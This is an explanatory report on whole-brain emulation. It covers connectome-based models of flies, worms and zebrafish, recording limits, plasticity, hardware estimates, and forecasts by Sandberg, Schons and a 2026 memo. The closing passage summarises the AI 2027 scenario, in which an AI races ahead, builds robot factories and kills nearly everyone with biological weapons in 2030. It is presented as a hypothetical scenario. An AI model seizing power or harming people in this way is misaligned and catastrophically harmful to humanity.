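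Schons estimates that even one simulated neuron with a few synapses has hundreds of parameters, and a detailed one can have millions. Schuecker, Schmidt and colleagues conclude in *Fundamental Activity Constraints Lead to Specific Interpretations of the Connectome* (2017) that realistic models of spiking networks are necessarily underconstrained, even with the best available connectivity data.

### How far the wiring narrows the choice

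A connectome still rules out many possible models of a brain. In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied how much it narrows them down, using artificial networks whose activity they already knew. One network, the teacher, stood in for a brain. A second, the student, had the teacher's wiring but not the properties of its neurons, such as how readily each one responds. They adjusted the student until it matched the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons, then checked its predictions for the others.

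*Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* reports that a model given only a network's wiring often got its activity wrong. Adding recordings from a small subset of neurons fixed this, but a model with recordings and no wiring couldn't infer the activity of the unrecorded neurons. The number of recorded neurons needed depended on how many independent patterns the network's activity contained, not on how many neurons it had.

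That is encouraging for modelling a large brain, provided its activity is made up of relatively few patterns. But the student and teacher obeyed the same kind of equation, so the experiment tested the effect of missing values but not of missing mechanisms. If real neurons also respond to a hormone that the model omits, a few more recordings may not fix the model.

Training a model on a task can partly replace recordings of neurons. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) gave a network the wiring of 64 cell types in the fly's visual system and trained it to detect motion. The trained network predicted how real cells respond. Versions with the same wiring but random parameters were poor at predicting which direction of motion each cell responds to most. The method works because researchers have a fair idea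 of what a motion circuit is for, but nobody can specify a comparable task for a whole human brain.

### What recordings add, and where they stop

Modellers can use some recordings of living brains to tune their models' parameters and set others aside to test the result. Electrodes can time a spike to the millisecond but record from only hundreds to a few thousand neurons. Calcium imaging covers far more. Researchers engineer neurons to make a protein that glows when calcium rushes in during activity, then film the glow. This measures spikes only indirectly, and at the usual 1 to 30 frames a second it misses individual spikes in many kinds of neuron.

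Even in the smallest brain, recordings of neural activity miss many of the neurons. According to Schons, the best recordings of *C. elegans* capture about half its 300 neurons while the worm is held still, and less than a third while it crawls. A crawling worm's head swings nearly twice its own width every second, and its body coils into shapes that tracking software can't follow. In mice, the largest recording covers about one million of 70 million neurons.

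Recording a million neurons 20 times a second yields 20 million data points a second. Schons calculates that recording every neuron in a mouse brain 200 times a second would yield 14 billion data points a second, 700 times as many, and that doing the same for a human brain would yield 17.2 trillion. Faster methods that track voltage directly have recorded tens of thousands of neurons, but only in larval zebrafish and for short periods.

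Zanichelli and colleagues think that physical constraints will keep recordings of whole mammalian brains extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. Researchers can image dead tissue over years, but they have to record a living brain in real time and through the tissue in the way. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect maps of mammalian brains to advance faster than recordings. They propose learning how structure predicts function in worms, flies and fish, where researchers can measure both, and then applying the results to larger brains. They also want experimenters to stimulate or silence chosen neurons with light and measure the effects, because passive recordings often can't distinguish between models.

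The best mammalian models so far cover small regions. Ito, Haufler and colleagues (2026), in *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit*, fitted a model of about 67,000 neurons in mouse visual cortex, or about 0.1% of a mouse's neurons, to data on wiring, synapses, cell types and activity. After training on brief responses to moving stripes, the model also reproduced responses to natural scenes, which is good evidence that the fit captured more than its training examples.

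### A fish with both a recording and a map

Larval zebrafish are transparent, so researchers can film nearly the whole brain and then map the same animal's wiring. *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) provides two hours of activity from 71,721 neurons in one six-day-old fish. The experimenters held its head still and projected moving patterns around it, while sensors on its tail picked up its attempts to swim. The microscope imaged the whole brain every 0.9 seconds.

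The benchmark asks a model to predict the next 32 images, about half a minute, from either the last 4 or the last 256. For each step $h$ into the future, its score is the average gap between the predicted and the recorded activity,

$$\text{MAE}_h = \frac{1}{|S|\,N}\sum_{t \in S}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\hat{A}^{\,t}_{h,n} - A^{t}_{h,n}\right|,$$

where $N$ is the number of neurons and $S$ the set of moments from which a prediction starts. Models may train on most of the data from eight kinds of visual stimulus. The ninth is kept entirely for testing.

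Most models beat simple baselines, such as repeating each neuron's recent average, but Lueckmann and colleagues see a lot of room for improvement. A network that worked directly on the 3D video did best overall. Models that took each neuron's activity as a separate series seemed to make little use of other neurons' activity. Lückmann and Januszewski (2025) add in *Improving brain models with ZAPBench* that longer clips reduced the error and that some brain regions were harder to predict than others.

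None of these first models used the fish's wiring, and the benchmark's rules allow any method, so a model could get the top score and still be only a simulation. It will be more interesting to test whether adding the connectome improves predictions.

That test has to wait because this zebrafish connectome was still incomplete in September 2026, the year researchers had expected a finished one. According to Janelia's project page, *Fish Fire&Wire*, the draft has about 140,000 neurons and needs about 35 person-years of human annotation to complete. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, reported on 3 September that a preliminary version was available and the fully proofread map was still "upcoming". Laboratories that use the drafts must agree not to submit papers or preprints before December 2027.

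The map and the recording will also overlap only partly. Zanichelli and colleagues put the best zebrafish recordings at about 80% of the brain, but 71,721 neurons is only about half of the 140,000 in the draft map. Chen (2026), in *Connectivity and Dynamics Across an Entire Vertebrate Brain*, claims matches for "a majority" of neurons, which is consistent with that fraction. Harvard University's Fish1, a map of a different zebrafish, identifies some cells as excitatory or inhibitory but has no accompanying activity recordings.

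### The fly that eats and grooms

Shiu and colleagues had no recording of the whole fly brain to fit, so they did almost no fitting. They set $W$ so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second drove MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's feeding tube, to roughly 80% of its maximum rate. They then compared the model's predictions with real flies, without adjusting any of the model's 127,400 neurons.

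In the largest test, researchers activated 106 types of neuron in the model and used light to activate the same types in living flies. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its feeding tube, and 10 did. Of the 95 types that it predicted would do nothing, 4 caused an extension. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%, which is probably the source of the "95% accuracy" in Eon's announcement, as reposted in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*. But only 14 of the 106 types caused an extension in real flies, so always guessing "no effect" would have scored 87%.

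The model was right on 91% of the 164 predictions that the team could test, or 84% without that screen. Shuffling the connection strengths gave better evidence. Sugar input activated MN9 in every run with the real connectome, but in only 1 of 100 runs with shuffled strengths. The model also predicted that one class of taste neuron, which researchers had thought signalled an attractive taste, would suppress feeding, though not enough to overcome strong sugar. Experiments on flies confirmed both parts of the prediction.

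The model does well with one adjustable number, $W$, even though wiring leaves so much open, because the questions were coarse. The team mostly asked whether a strong signal from the senses would reach a particular motor neuron, which depends mainly on the wiring and the signs of the connections. Changing $W$ by 30% in either direction only lowered accuracy to between 85% and 88%. Shiu and colleagues don't expect the model's firing rates to be right.

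Mistakes about whether a connection excites or inhibits harm the model's predictions much more. Glutamate can do either in flies, and the team assumed it always inhibits. When they assumed it always excites, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model, and false alarms in the screen rose from 1% to 16%.

The model also omits features of real circuits. Its neurons are silent unless stimulated, so inhibiting one has no effect. This may be why the model missed a cell type that works by inhibiting an inhibitor. It also doesn't include neuromodulators, electrical junctions between cells, or hunger. A neuron called Usnea seemed unimportant in the model but matters a great deal for feeding in real flies. When the team blocked the processing of neuropeptides (small signalling proteins) in that neuron, flies behaved as if it had been silenced, so it probably works through a chemical signal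 that the wiring map doesn't show.

### Giving the fly a body

The virtual fly in Eon Systems' video combines this brain model with a simulated body that has 87 joints. Eon's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes how the two interact. Virtual sugar or dust activates sensory neurons, the brain model runs for 15 milliseconds, and the firing of a few output neurons sets commands such as forward speed, turning and grooming. The body then moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses, and the cycle repeats. Eon also attached a model of the visual system but calls it somewhat "decorative" because it has little influence on behaviour so far.

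Separate controllers that had learned to imitate real flies turn each command into the leg movements for walking, and Eon chose by hand how strongly each output neuron affects them. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that a real fly uses about 15,000 neurons in its nerve cord for this, and that Eon simulated none of them. The male fly map published in September 2026 includes the nerve cord's wiring.

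The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* quotes Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at Janelia, who suspects that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. The article reports that Eon used reinforcement learning to join the parts, but Eon itself describes hand-set links and controllers trained by imitation. Turaga's objection to the walking holds either way. Shiu, who now works at Eon, told The Transmitter that the result was not a full copy of a fly and that "digital twin" or "embodied model" might be a better name.

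The objection is weaker for feeding and grooming, because the brain model determines when they start. Shuffling the connection strengths in Eon's fly would probably stop it eating but leave its gait intact, and running that control would show how much the connectome contributes. The worm-controlled fly in *The digital sphinx* needs similar checks. Reviewers asked the team to replace the worm's connectome with a random or shuffled network, because the paper asserted, without testing it, that a random one would do equally well.

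### A detailed worm and an enormous human model

BAAIWorm, which a team at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published in 2024, has far more detail per neuron than the fly model. It represents 136 of the worm's 302 neurons, each divided into several compartments, and connects them to a soft body in simulated fluid. The team adjusted the connections until the activity of pairs of neurons rose and fell together roughly as it does in recordings, and the model worm wriggled towards food. The model doesn't learn, and it includes fewer than half of the worm's neurons, well short of the 90% that Zanichelli and colleagues require of a whole-brain model.

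A worm model may need signals that travel outside the wiring more than it needs extra detail inside each neuron. Shiu and colleagues cite experiments on *C. elegans* in which anatomical wiring was a poor guide to how activity spread from one neuron to others, probably because worm neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they don't touch. An emulation that omitted those chemicals would send activity to the wrong places even if its wiring were correct.

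At the other extreme, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion neurons in 2024. Schons reports that the model ran on 14,000 GPUs (the chips used for most AI computing) and took about ten hours to simulate about five minutes of brain activity, which is 1/120th of real speed. The team estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain. Such a scan has a resolution of roughly a cubic millimetre, a volume that holds about 70,000 neurons on average, so it can suggest how strongly regions are connected but can't show which neuron connects to which. The team also gave each neuron only 600 synapses on average, a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

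The run is therefore better evidence about computers than about brains. It has as many neurons as a human emulation would, but its wiring is a statistical guess, so it doesn't meet even the minimal standard. It also isn't an emulation of the man whose scan it started from, because the scanner couldn't detect anything his synapses had stored.

### Why fixed synapses cannot learn

In the fly model, voltages fade with a time constant of 20 milliseconds and inputs with a time constant of 5 milliseconds, so almost nothing is left of a single input after a tenth of a second. A network with loops can hold information for longer by keeping activity going, as a fly does to remember which way it is facing, but the information is lost when the activity stops. An experience can affect a model for days or years only if it changes some lasting part of the model.

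Plasticity rules specify how. One well-studied example is spike-timing-dependent plasticity, which changes a synapse according to the interval $\Delta t$ between a spike in the sending neuron and a spike in the receiving one:

$$\Delta w = \begin{cases} A_+ \, e^{-\Delta t/\tau_+} & \text{if the sender fires first} \\ -A_- \, e^{-\Delta t/\tau_-} & \text{if the receiver fires first} \end{cases}$$

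Here $\Delta t$ is the length of the interval, $A_+$ and $A_-$ set the largest possible changes, and $\tau_+$ and $\tau_-$ set how quickly the effect shrinks as the spikes get further apart.

Suppose neuron A in the earlier example responds to a smell and neuron B triggers feeding. At first, the synapses from A to B are too weak for A to make B fire. If sugar repeatedly makes B fire just after the smell has activated A, those synapses strengthen. Once they have doubled in strength, the smell alone makes B fire. A model with fixed synapses can't learn this association, however many times the smell and sugar are paired.

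Zanichelli and colleagues grade models on plasticity, from static models, through those with short-term changes and spike-timing rules, to networks that grow new connections and prune old ones. Most of the models above are at or near the static end. Eon says its fly model largely lacks plasticity and learning.

A connectome can't supply the rules by which synapses change, because it records synapses at a single moment. To find those rules, researchers have to stimulate living neurons and measure their synapses before and after, and the rules can differ between types of cell. Some researchers are now combining the two kinds of evidence. Januszewski and Jain describe a study, led by Columbia University and published in September 2026, that mapped part of the hindbrain of the elephantnose fish, which senses its surroundings with electricity. The team combined the wiring of this circuit, which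 learns to predict sensory signals, with other data on plasticity. Januszewski and Jain call the result the most complete mechanistic model of learning in a vertebrate brain so far, though it covers one circuit whose job is unusually well understood.

### Can anyone read a memory from structure?

A scan of a dead brain might contain the person's memories even if nobody could decode them. If it did, an emulation with the right equations could recall those memories without anyone knowing which synapses were responsible. Decoding is still worth attempting, because researchers can try it on a small part of an animal's brain long before they can emulate a whole human brain.

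Surgeons sometimes cool patients until electrical activity in the brain stops, and the patients usually wake with their old memories. Long-term memory must therefore be stored in a physical structure that outlasts this activity. Synapses are the leading candidate. Larger synapses tend to be stronger, and electron microscopes measure size well.

Sceptics can accept all of that and still doubt that a wiring map is enough. The features that survive cooling might include the number of receptors at a synapse, the mix of ion channels that sets how excitable a neuron is, or chemical changes inside the cell, and ordinary electron microscopy captures very little of this. The Usnea neuron supports this doubt somewhat, because nothing in its wiring suggested that it was important. But it belongs to an innate feeding circuit, so it is evidence about function in general more than about memory. Labelling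 molecules in expanded tissue could recover some of the missing information, if researchers knew which molecules to label. Neuroscientists surveyed on the question disagree widely about the odds.

Aspirational Neuroscience, a group that promotes research on how brains store memories, offers a $100,000 prize for decoding a non-trivial memory from a static map of a brain. A winning team would presumably have to recover something the animal had learned, because wiring shared by the whole species doesn't hold any individual's memories.

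In 2009 the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung suggested looking for a learned song in the wiring of a zebra finch's brain. A young male learns the song from an adult, and as he sings it, neurons in a region called HVC fire in a fixed order. If each group of neurons excites the next, a connectome of HVC should reveal that order, which researchers could check against recordings made while the bird was alive. Success would show that a learned sequence is visible in the wiring. To recover the tune, researchers would also have to work out which sound each step produces. A person's memory of a conversation is unlikely to be laid out as neatly as a birdsong.

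### What hardware a human brain would need

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that each neuron in a mouse brain model needs 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory and 0.3 to 4 million calculations a second, depending on whether the neuron is modelled as a single point or as five compartments. If human neurons needed the same, 86 billion of them would need 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes of memory and up to about $3 \times 10^{17}$ calculations a second, while the fastest supercomputers already exceed $10^{18}$ a second.

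| Estimate for a human brain | Level of detail | Memory | Calculations per second or hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zanichelli and colleagues' mouse figures, scaled up | Point neurons to five compartments | 1.3–2.6 petabytes | $0.3$–$3 \times 10^{17}$ |
| Schons | Simplest possible neurons | Not stated | 20,000 GPUs |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Spiking neurons | About 10 petabytes | $10^{18}$ |
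| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Neurons in many compartments, with ion channels | About 10 petabytes | $10^{22}$ |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | The same plus concentrations of metabolites | About 1,000 petabytes | $10^{25}$ |

Estimates vary mostly because forecasters disagree about how much biological detail an emulation needs. Most people in Sandberg and Bostrom's poll favoured a level somewhere between spiking neurons and metabolites, and the computing required increases ten-million-fold across that range. Until someone emulates a small animal and finds out which details can be left out, forecasters have to choose which level to assume.

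Unlike the other estimates, those in GPUs depend on the chip. Schons estimates 20 GPUs for a mouse, about enough to hold one to two terabytes at 80 gigabytes each. Newer chips hold 288 gigabytes, so a mouse model would fit on four to eight of them and a human model on about 4,500 to 9,000.

A model can fit into memory and still run slowly. The Fudan team's model ran 120 times slower than a brain, even though it used 14,000 GPUs and had far too few synapses. Schons blames the time that chips spend moving data. Every spike has to reach thousands of other neurons, many of them stored on other chips, so faster arithmetic helps little if the connections between chips stay slow. Adding plasticity would make this worse, because the computer would have to rewrite the synapses as well as read them.

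Fitting the model also takes computing time. Ito and colleagues trained their 67,000 neurons in about 6.5 hours on one GPU. If the time grew in proportion to the number of neurons, a human brain would take 8 million GPU-hours, or about 17 days on 20,000 GPUs. The real figure would surely be higher, since a larger network has longer connections and more varied cells. A large AI company could afford the computing even if it took a hundred times the estimate, but no one can make the recordings needed to fit the model.

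## Calculations of when human brain emulation could arrive

The best-known dates for human brain emulation were originally estimates of when enough computing power would be affordable. For each level of biological detail, Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap took the computing power required and extended the trend in computer prices to find the year when a project could afford it. The calculation left out scanning and neuroscience. Later forecasts added both, and some forecasters now ask how much sooner emulation would come if advanced AI did most of the research.

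### The dates in the 2008 roadmap

The roadmap used two price trends. The computing power that a dollar buys grows tenfold every 6.4 years on the trend for commodity computers and every 3.7 years on the trend for supercomputers.

| Level of detail | Calculations a second | Earliest year, commodity trend | Earliest year, supercomputer trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Populations of neurons | $10^{15}$ | 2023 | 2008 |
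| Spiking neurons | $10^{18}$ | 2042 | 2019 |
| Neurons in many compartments, with ion channels | $10^{22}$ | 2068 | 2033 |
| The same plus metabolites | $10^{25}$ | 2087 | 2044 |
| The same plus proteins | $10^{26}$ | 2093 | 2048 |
| Individual molecules | $10^{43}$ | 2201 | 2111 |

The roadmap labels both columns as dates for a $1 million computer. On the commodity trend, $1 million bought $2.33 \times 10^{12}$ calculations a second in 2007. An emulation using spiking neurons needs about 430,000 times that speed, or 5.6 tenfold increases. At 6.4 years per tenfold increase, that takes about 36 years, which gives a date of 2042.

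The supercomputer column doesn't match its label. Its dates assume the project could already buy about $10^{15}$ calculations a second in 2008. That was the performance of Roadrunner, then the world's fastest computer, which cost about $100 million. At the roadmap's price for supercomputing, a $1 million machine would reach each level 7.4 years later, in 2026 for spiking neurons and 2041 for neurons with compartments.

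Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if modelling compartments and ion channels gives enough detail, human emulation should be possible before mid-century, and emulation of simple mammals one or two decades earlier. On the slower trend, human emulation before mid-century requires a budget of $1 billion, which moves the estimated date from 2068 to 2049.

So far the slower commodity trend has held up much better than the supercomputer trend. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, does about 67 trillion calculations a second without its matrix units, which brain models can't use. At roughly $30,000 a chip, $1 million buys about $2 \times 10^{15}$ calculations a second. For 2026, the commodity trend predicted $2$–$3 \times 10^{15}$ and the supercomputer trend about $10^{18}$.

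### How Sandberg's 2014 model works

Affordable computing is only one of the things an emulation needs. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, added scanning and the neuroscience needed to turn a scan into a running model. A Monte Carlo model draws a random value for each uncertain quantity, works out the result, and repeats this many times, so that the spread of results shows how uncertain the answer is. In each run, emulation arrives when the last of three components does:

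$$T_{\text{emulation}} = \max(T_{\text{hardware}},\; T_{\text{scanning}},\; T_{\text{neuroscience}})$$

The model draws these quantities:

- *Level of detail.* A normal distribution over the roadmap's levels, centred on the detailed side of electrophysiology (compartments and ion channels), with a spread of one level. This sets the computing requirement $C$.
- *Computing budget.* Between $1 million and $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely. Call this $B$.
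- *Computing power per dollar.* An S-shaped curve $M(t)$, which Sandberg fitted to a random resample of historical data. Each run gets its own curve, and every curve eventually levels off.
- *Start of serious research.* Some time in the 30 years after 2014. Sandberg means a shift from small exploratory scans to an industrial effort aimed at whole brains.
- *Scanning delay.* A normal distribution with a mean of 10 years and a standard deviation of 10, counted from the start of research. The model turns negative values positive.
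- *Neuroscience delay.* A broader distribution, with a standard deviation of 30 years, counted from the same start.

The hardware becomes affordable in the year $t$ when $M(t) \times B = C$, that is, when the budget $B$ buys the computing power $C$ needed to run one emulation in real time. If $M(t)$, the computing power per unit of money, levels off below $C/B$, the hardware never becomes affordable on that budget.

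The three draws below are invented. To keep the arithmetic simple, their hardware dates use the roadmap's commodity trend instead of an S-curve.

| Draw | Detail and budget | Hardware | Research starts | Scanning | Neuroscience | Emulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Compartments, $100 million | 2055 | 2020 | 2028 | 2045 | 2055 |
| B | Spiking neurons, $1 million | 2042 | 2035 | 2047 | 2080 | 2080 |
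| C | Spiking neurons, $10 million | 2036 | 2040 | 2062 | 2046 | 2062 |

In draw A, research starts early and goes well. Scanning takes 8 years and neuroscience 25, but the project then waits ten more years for an affordable computer. In draw B, neuroscience takes 45 years and finishes long after the computer and the scanner are ready. In draw C, scanning takes 22 years and delays the whole project.

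The median dates for the three components are 2042 for hardware, 2047 for scanning and 2046 for neuroscience. The median date for emulation is 2062, 15 years after the latest of these, because emulation in each run has to wait for the last component, which is often one that arrives well after its own median date.

Probabilities show the same effect. If each of the three components independently had an even chance of being ready by 2050, the chance that all would be ready by then would be one in eight. In Sandberg's model, scanning and neuroscience share a starting date, so they tend to be early or late together. This raises the chance somewhat, but to no more than one in four, because hardware is drawn separately.

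### What the model found

Sandberg ran 100,000 scenarios. Among those in which emulation arrived, the median date was 2064, with a quarter of the dates before 2053 and a quarter after 2080. The chance of arrival before 2040 was 2.4%. Hardware arrived last in 56% of scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

These dates come only from runs in which emulation arrived. In 20% of runs it never did, because computing levelled off too soon. Counting those runs lowers the chance of emulation by 2064 from 50% to 40%, and by 2080 from 75% to 60%, so the date with even odds moves to the early 2070s. Sandberg warns against taking the 20% as a serious estimate of the chance of failure. The model also assumes that brains are computable and that a scan can capture whatever matters. Someone who thought it only 70% likely that both assumptions hold would put the chance of emulation by 2064 at 28%.

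The 2064 date comes from this 2014 paper, not from the 2008 roadmap, which contains only the hardware dates above and no probability distribution.

People would get more or less warning depending on which component comes last. If hardware is last, researchers will already have emulated smaller animals, and everyone can watch the price of a human-scale computer fall. If neuroscience is last, a breakthrough could come after decades of apparent failure, when computing is already cheap. In the most extreme runs, $1 million would pay for billions of emulations as soon as the first one worked, though Sandberg questions how plausible those runs are. The model leaves out the cost of energy, although some of its early emulations would use more electricity than the whole world generated in 2010.

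### How much depends on the computing curve

Sandberg repeated the calculation with a second set of computing data, compiled by the economist William Nordhaus, and then with an exponential curve that never levels off.

| Computing assumption | Median, if it arrives | Middle half of dates | Runs that never arrive | Usually last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve, main data | 2064 | 2053–2080 | 20% | Hardware (56%) |
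| S-curve, Nordhaus data | 2059 | 2047–2074 | 51% | Neuroscience (51%) |
| Exponential | 2115 | 2101–2129 | None | Hardware |

The Nordhaus data bring the median date forward by five years, but that median leaves out the runs that fail, which are more than half of the total. The failed runs are the ones that needed the most computing power, so leaving them out makes the remaining dates look early. Across all runs, the chance of emulation by 2059 is about 25%.

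Using an exponential curve instead of an S-curve delays the median arrival date by half a century, because the exponential follows the long-run trend and misses the faster growth after 2000. The S-curves capture that growth before they flatten. Sandberg says that alternative data and curves don't change his conclusions drastically. That is true of his general point that the odds could go from negligible to serious within a few decades, but the date depends heavily on the choice of curve.

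The paper may also contain a unit error. It says a protein-level simulation requires roughly $10^{27}$ MIPS. One MIPS is a million instructions a second, so this is $10^{33}$ instructions a second, whereas the roadmap's figure for proteins is $10^{26}$ calculations a second. Perhaps the text just names the wrong unit. But if the model itself used the roadmap's figures as MIPS, it overstated the computing power required by a factor of a million, which would delay hardware by 38 years on the commodity trend. Correcting this would make the predicted arrival of emulation earlier, and hardware would delay it in far fewer runs.

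### The assumptions twelve years later

Sandberg presents the model as a way to explore assumptions and says it mostly combines his own guesses, some of which can now be checked.

On the median S-curve, computing power per dollar rises from about 1 MIPS in 2007 to $7.7 \times 10^{20}$ MIPS in 2100. That requires an average tenfold gain every four and a half years. Judging by the H100, the actual pace since 2007 has been closer to a tenfold gain every six years.

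However, emulation may also need less computing power than Sandberg assumed. Schons estimates 20,000 GPUs for the simplest possible neurons. A 2026 memo on whether emulation will matter for the AI transition gives the same number for more realistic neurons that can also learn. It relies on software shortcuts, such as updating a synapse only when a spike arrives. At $30,000 each, 20,000 GPUs would cost $600 million, which is within the model's budget range. A project with $1 billion might therefore already be able to afford the hardware, if the shortcuts work at that scale. If emulation instead needs the roadmap's $10^{22}$ calculations a second, the GPUs would cost about $4.5 trillion.

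Small animals provide better evidence that hardware isn't the main obstacle. According to Schons, a single 1980s chip could run about 2,000 simple neurons, more than enough for a simple model of *C. elegans*. Yet around 40 years later, nobody has produced a good one. Schons blames the lack of data for setting the neurons' parameters, which in Sandberg's terms is a delay in neuroscience. Hardware's 56% share of the runs therefore looks too high.

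*The start of research.* Nearly 13 of the model's 30 possible starting years have passed. BRAIN CONNECTS is still aiming for only part of a mouse brain, so the industrial push towards whole human brains doesn't seem to have begun. This isn't very surprising, because the probability of a start by now was only about 43% in the model if every year was equally likely. Ruling out the early starts moves the average starting date from 2029 to about 2035.

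The model gives an 84% chance that scanning will succeed within 20 years of the start. Sandberg based the delay on the Human Genome Project. The 2023 estimate allowed up to 17 years for a mouse connectome, and a human brain is far larger. A more basic problem is that the model's budget covers only the computer. Most cost estimates for mapping a human brain are well above the $1 billion that the model allows for computing, so a lack of money could delay scanning even if the technology worked. Scanning would probably cause more than the 8% of delays that the model attributes to it.

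Sandberg calls the neuroscience the hardest part to estimate, because researchers won't know which past projects to compare it with until they have solved much of the problem. Work since 2014 hasn't narrowed the range much. The fly model shows that wiring alone can predict some innate behaviour, but researchers still can't say how long it will take to find the plasticity rules.

These corrections don't produce a new median date. Cheaper emulations would make the date earlier, while the late start and the missing scanning budget would make it later. The model's structure is more reliable than its numbers. Any forecast based only on the fastest-moving component will give too early a date.

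### Schons's timeline

Schons (2026) bases his dates on dozens of conversations with experts and on guesses from technological trends, rather than on a simulation. He expects an accurate emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly or a larval zebrafish, between 2029 and 2034. If that succeeds, he expects the first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s, at a cost of about $1 billion, and the first human emulation by the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions.

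His error margins are wide and nearly all on the late side. The costs could easily be ten times as high, the mouse emulation could take ten years longer, and the human one could take 20 to 50 years longer. That would put a human emulation between the late 2040s and the late 2090s. He calls these budgets and timelines optimistic, so the late 2040s is best read as the date if the work goes well. In Sandberg's main results, fewer than a quarter of the successful runs finish that early.

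Each date also depends on the one before. Schons gives no probabilities, but if each of the three steps had a 70% chance of being on time, given that the previous one was, the chance of meeting the late-2040s date would be about 34%.

The small-animal stage would need about $100 million, according to Schons. Most of it would pay for a production line that records the activity of several insect or fish brains and then maps the same brains. The first such dataset, for a single zebrafish, has cost more than $10 million since 2019, and he expects later ones to be much cheaper. With several datasets, researchers could test which kinds of data improve an emulation by adding or removing them, instead of relying on expert opinion as they do now. They could also use the results to decide what to collect from a mouse.

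His dates for mammals are less certain because nobody can record the activity of a whole mammalian brain, so much of it would have to be inferred from structure and molecules. He calls that approach speculative and underexplored, and suggests studies costing tens of millions of dollars to find out what data it needs. If it fails, the dates for mouse and human emulation lose most of their basis, even if fly emulation succeeds.

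His budget for a human emulation is also hard to reconcile with his other figures. He allows only tens of billions of dollars for the whole emulation, but he expects the first connectome alone to cost $100 billion at current prices. Either scanning gets several times cheaper by the 2040s, or the connectome uses up much of his tenfold margin.

Schons warns that all of these dates are for generic emulations, because no single brain is likely to provide enough data. Sandberg's model is less clear about this. It requires a scan of at least one human brain at the necessary resolution, which might preserve the donor's memories, but it includes no test of whether the emulation resembles the donor.

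### If advanced AI comes first

A forecast that runs to the late 2040s needs to account for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, that prediction markets and models based on computing trends put AGI in the 2030s. In the latest large survey of AI experts, the median estimate for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. Most of these estimates put AGI before Schons's human emulation.

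Schons expects AI to speed up some parts of the work enormously. He doubts that these gains will multiply, because the work consists of dozens of interdependent steps, each of which can fail. The slowest steps involve handling tissue, and chemistry and physics limit their speed. Researchers also need years of practice to learn many of the lab skills, the equipment is expensive, and work on human brain tissue raises ethical questions. New findings could also add tasks, for instance if modelling a neuron turned out to require hundreds of molecular labels.

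A simple formula shows what is at stake. Suppose a project needs $T_p$ years of physical work and $T_c$ years of thinking and programming, and AI makes the second part $s$ times faster. The total is then

$$T = T_p + \frac{T_c}{s}.$$

If a 20-year project consists of 8 years of physical work and 12 years of thinking, an AI that thinks 100 times as fast would cut it to about 8.1 years, and an infinitely fast one would cut it to 8. To finish in a year, the AI would also have to make the physical work at least eight times as fast, for example by running many more machines at once. The forecasts below differ mainly in their estimates of how much AI could speed up the physical work.

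### The case for a year or so after AGI

The 2026 memo assumes that AI would remove every obstacle except the physical ones. Software would trace and check neurons almost for free, and AI would design better experiments than people can. It then estimates how long the remaining work would take if money were no problem.

The AI would first need to learn the rules by which neurons work and change. It could find them by growing neurons in dishes, stimulating them, and then destroying them to read out the result. Neurons take one to three months to mature in a dish, and greater intelligence wouldn't shorten that. The author estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million and 100 million would cost $5–10 billion, but doesn't know how many would be enough. Detailed simulations of molecules might replace some of these measurements, though with current algorithms each simulated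 measurement costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a real one.

The next stage is a trial on at least one whole mouse brain, and probably several. The team can scan a person's brain only once, so it has to find out beforehand which molecules to record. Even if each round of building and testing takes only two months, the author expects this stage to take several months.

The human scan would come last. Preparing the tissue takes at least several weeks. Imaging it in a year would take about 16,000 fast light microscopes of a kind that doesn't exist yet, along with 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers or equivalent robots. Imaging it in three months would take about 64,000 microscopes. Manufacturers make a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year, so the scan would need a new industry, though the author thinks the instruments are simple enough to mass-produce.

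The author estimates that this would take about six months in total if everything works the first time and someone spends around $10 billion on equipment, but thinks more than a year is likelier. A careful team might also add a monkey stage between the mouse and the human. Both periods start when AGI arrives, so converting them to calendar dates requires a date for AGI.

The memo's arithmetic is rough in places. An AI model wrote most of the appendices, and one of them gives 6.5 hours as the time needed to image a cubic millimetre of tissue, but LICONN took that long to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. At the faster speed that the memo assumes elsewhere, a cubic millimetre would take nearly five days. This error doesn't affect the estimate of 16,000 microscopes, which comes from a separate calculation. A bigger problem is that the six-month estimate makes no allowance for failure.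 It also leaves out every delay that an AI could conceivably avoid, so it is more useful as a lower limit than as a forecast.

The author also doubts that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) would find a fundamentally better way to scan. The information is spread through 1,200 cubic centimetres of tissue in structures about 15 nanometres across, and no known signal could carry that much detail out of a living brain without damaging it. The author says they have not looked hard for alternatives.

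### Brain scans in 2030

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario of how AI might develop, with two endings. In the ending where companies keep racing, AI is far beyond human experts in every field by mid-2028. It then has factories built that produce a million robots a month by the end of that year. In mid-2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, and robots scan the victims' brains and store the results "for future study or revival".

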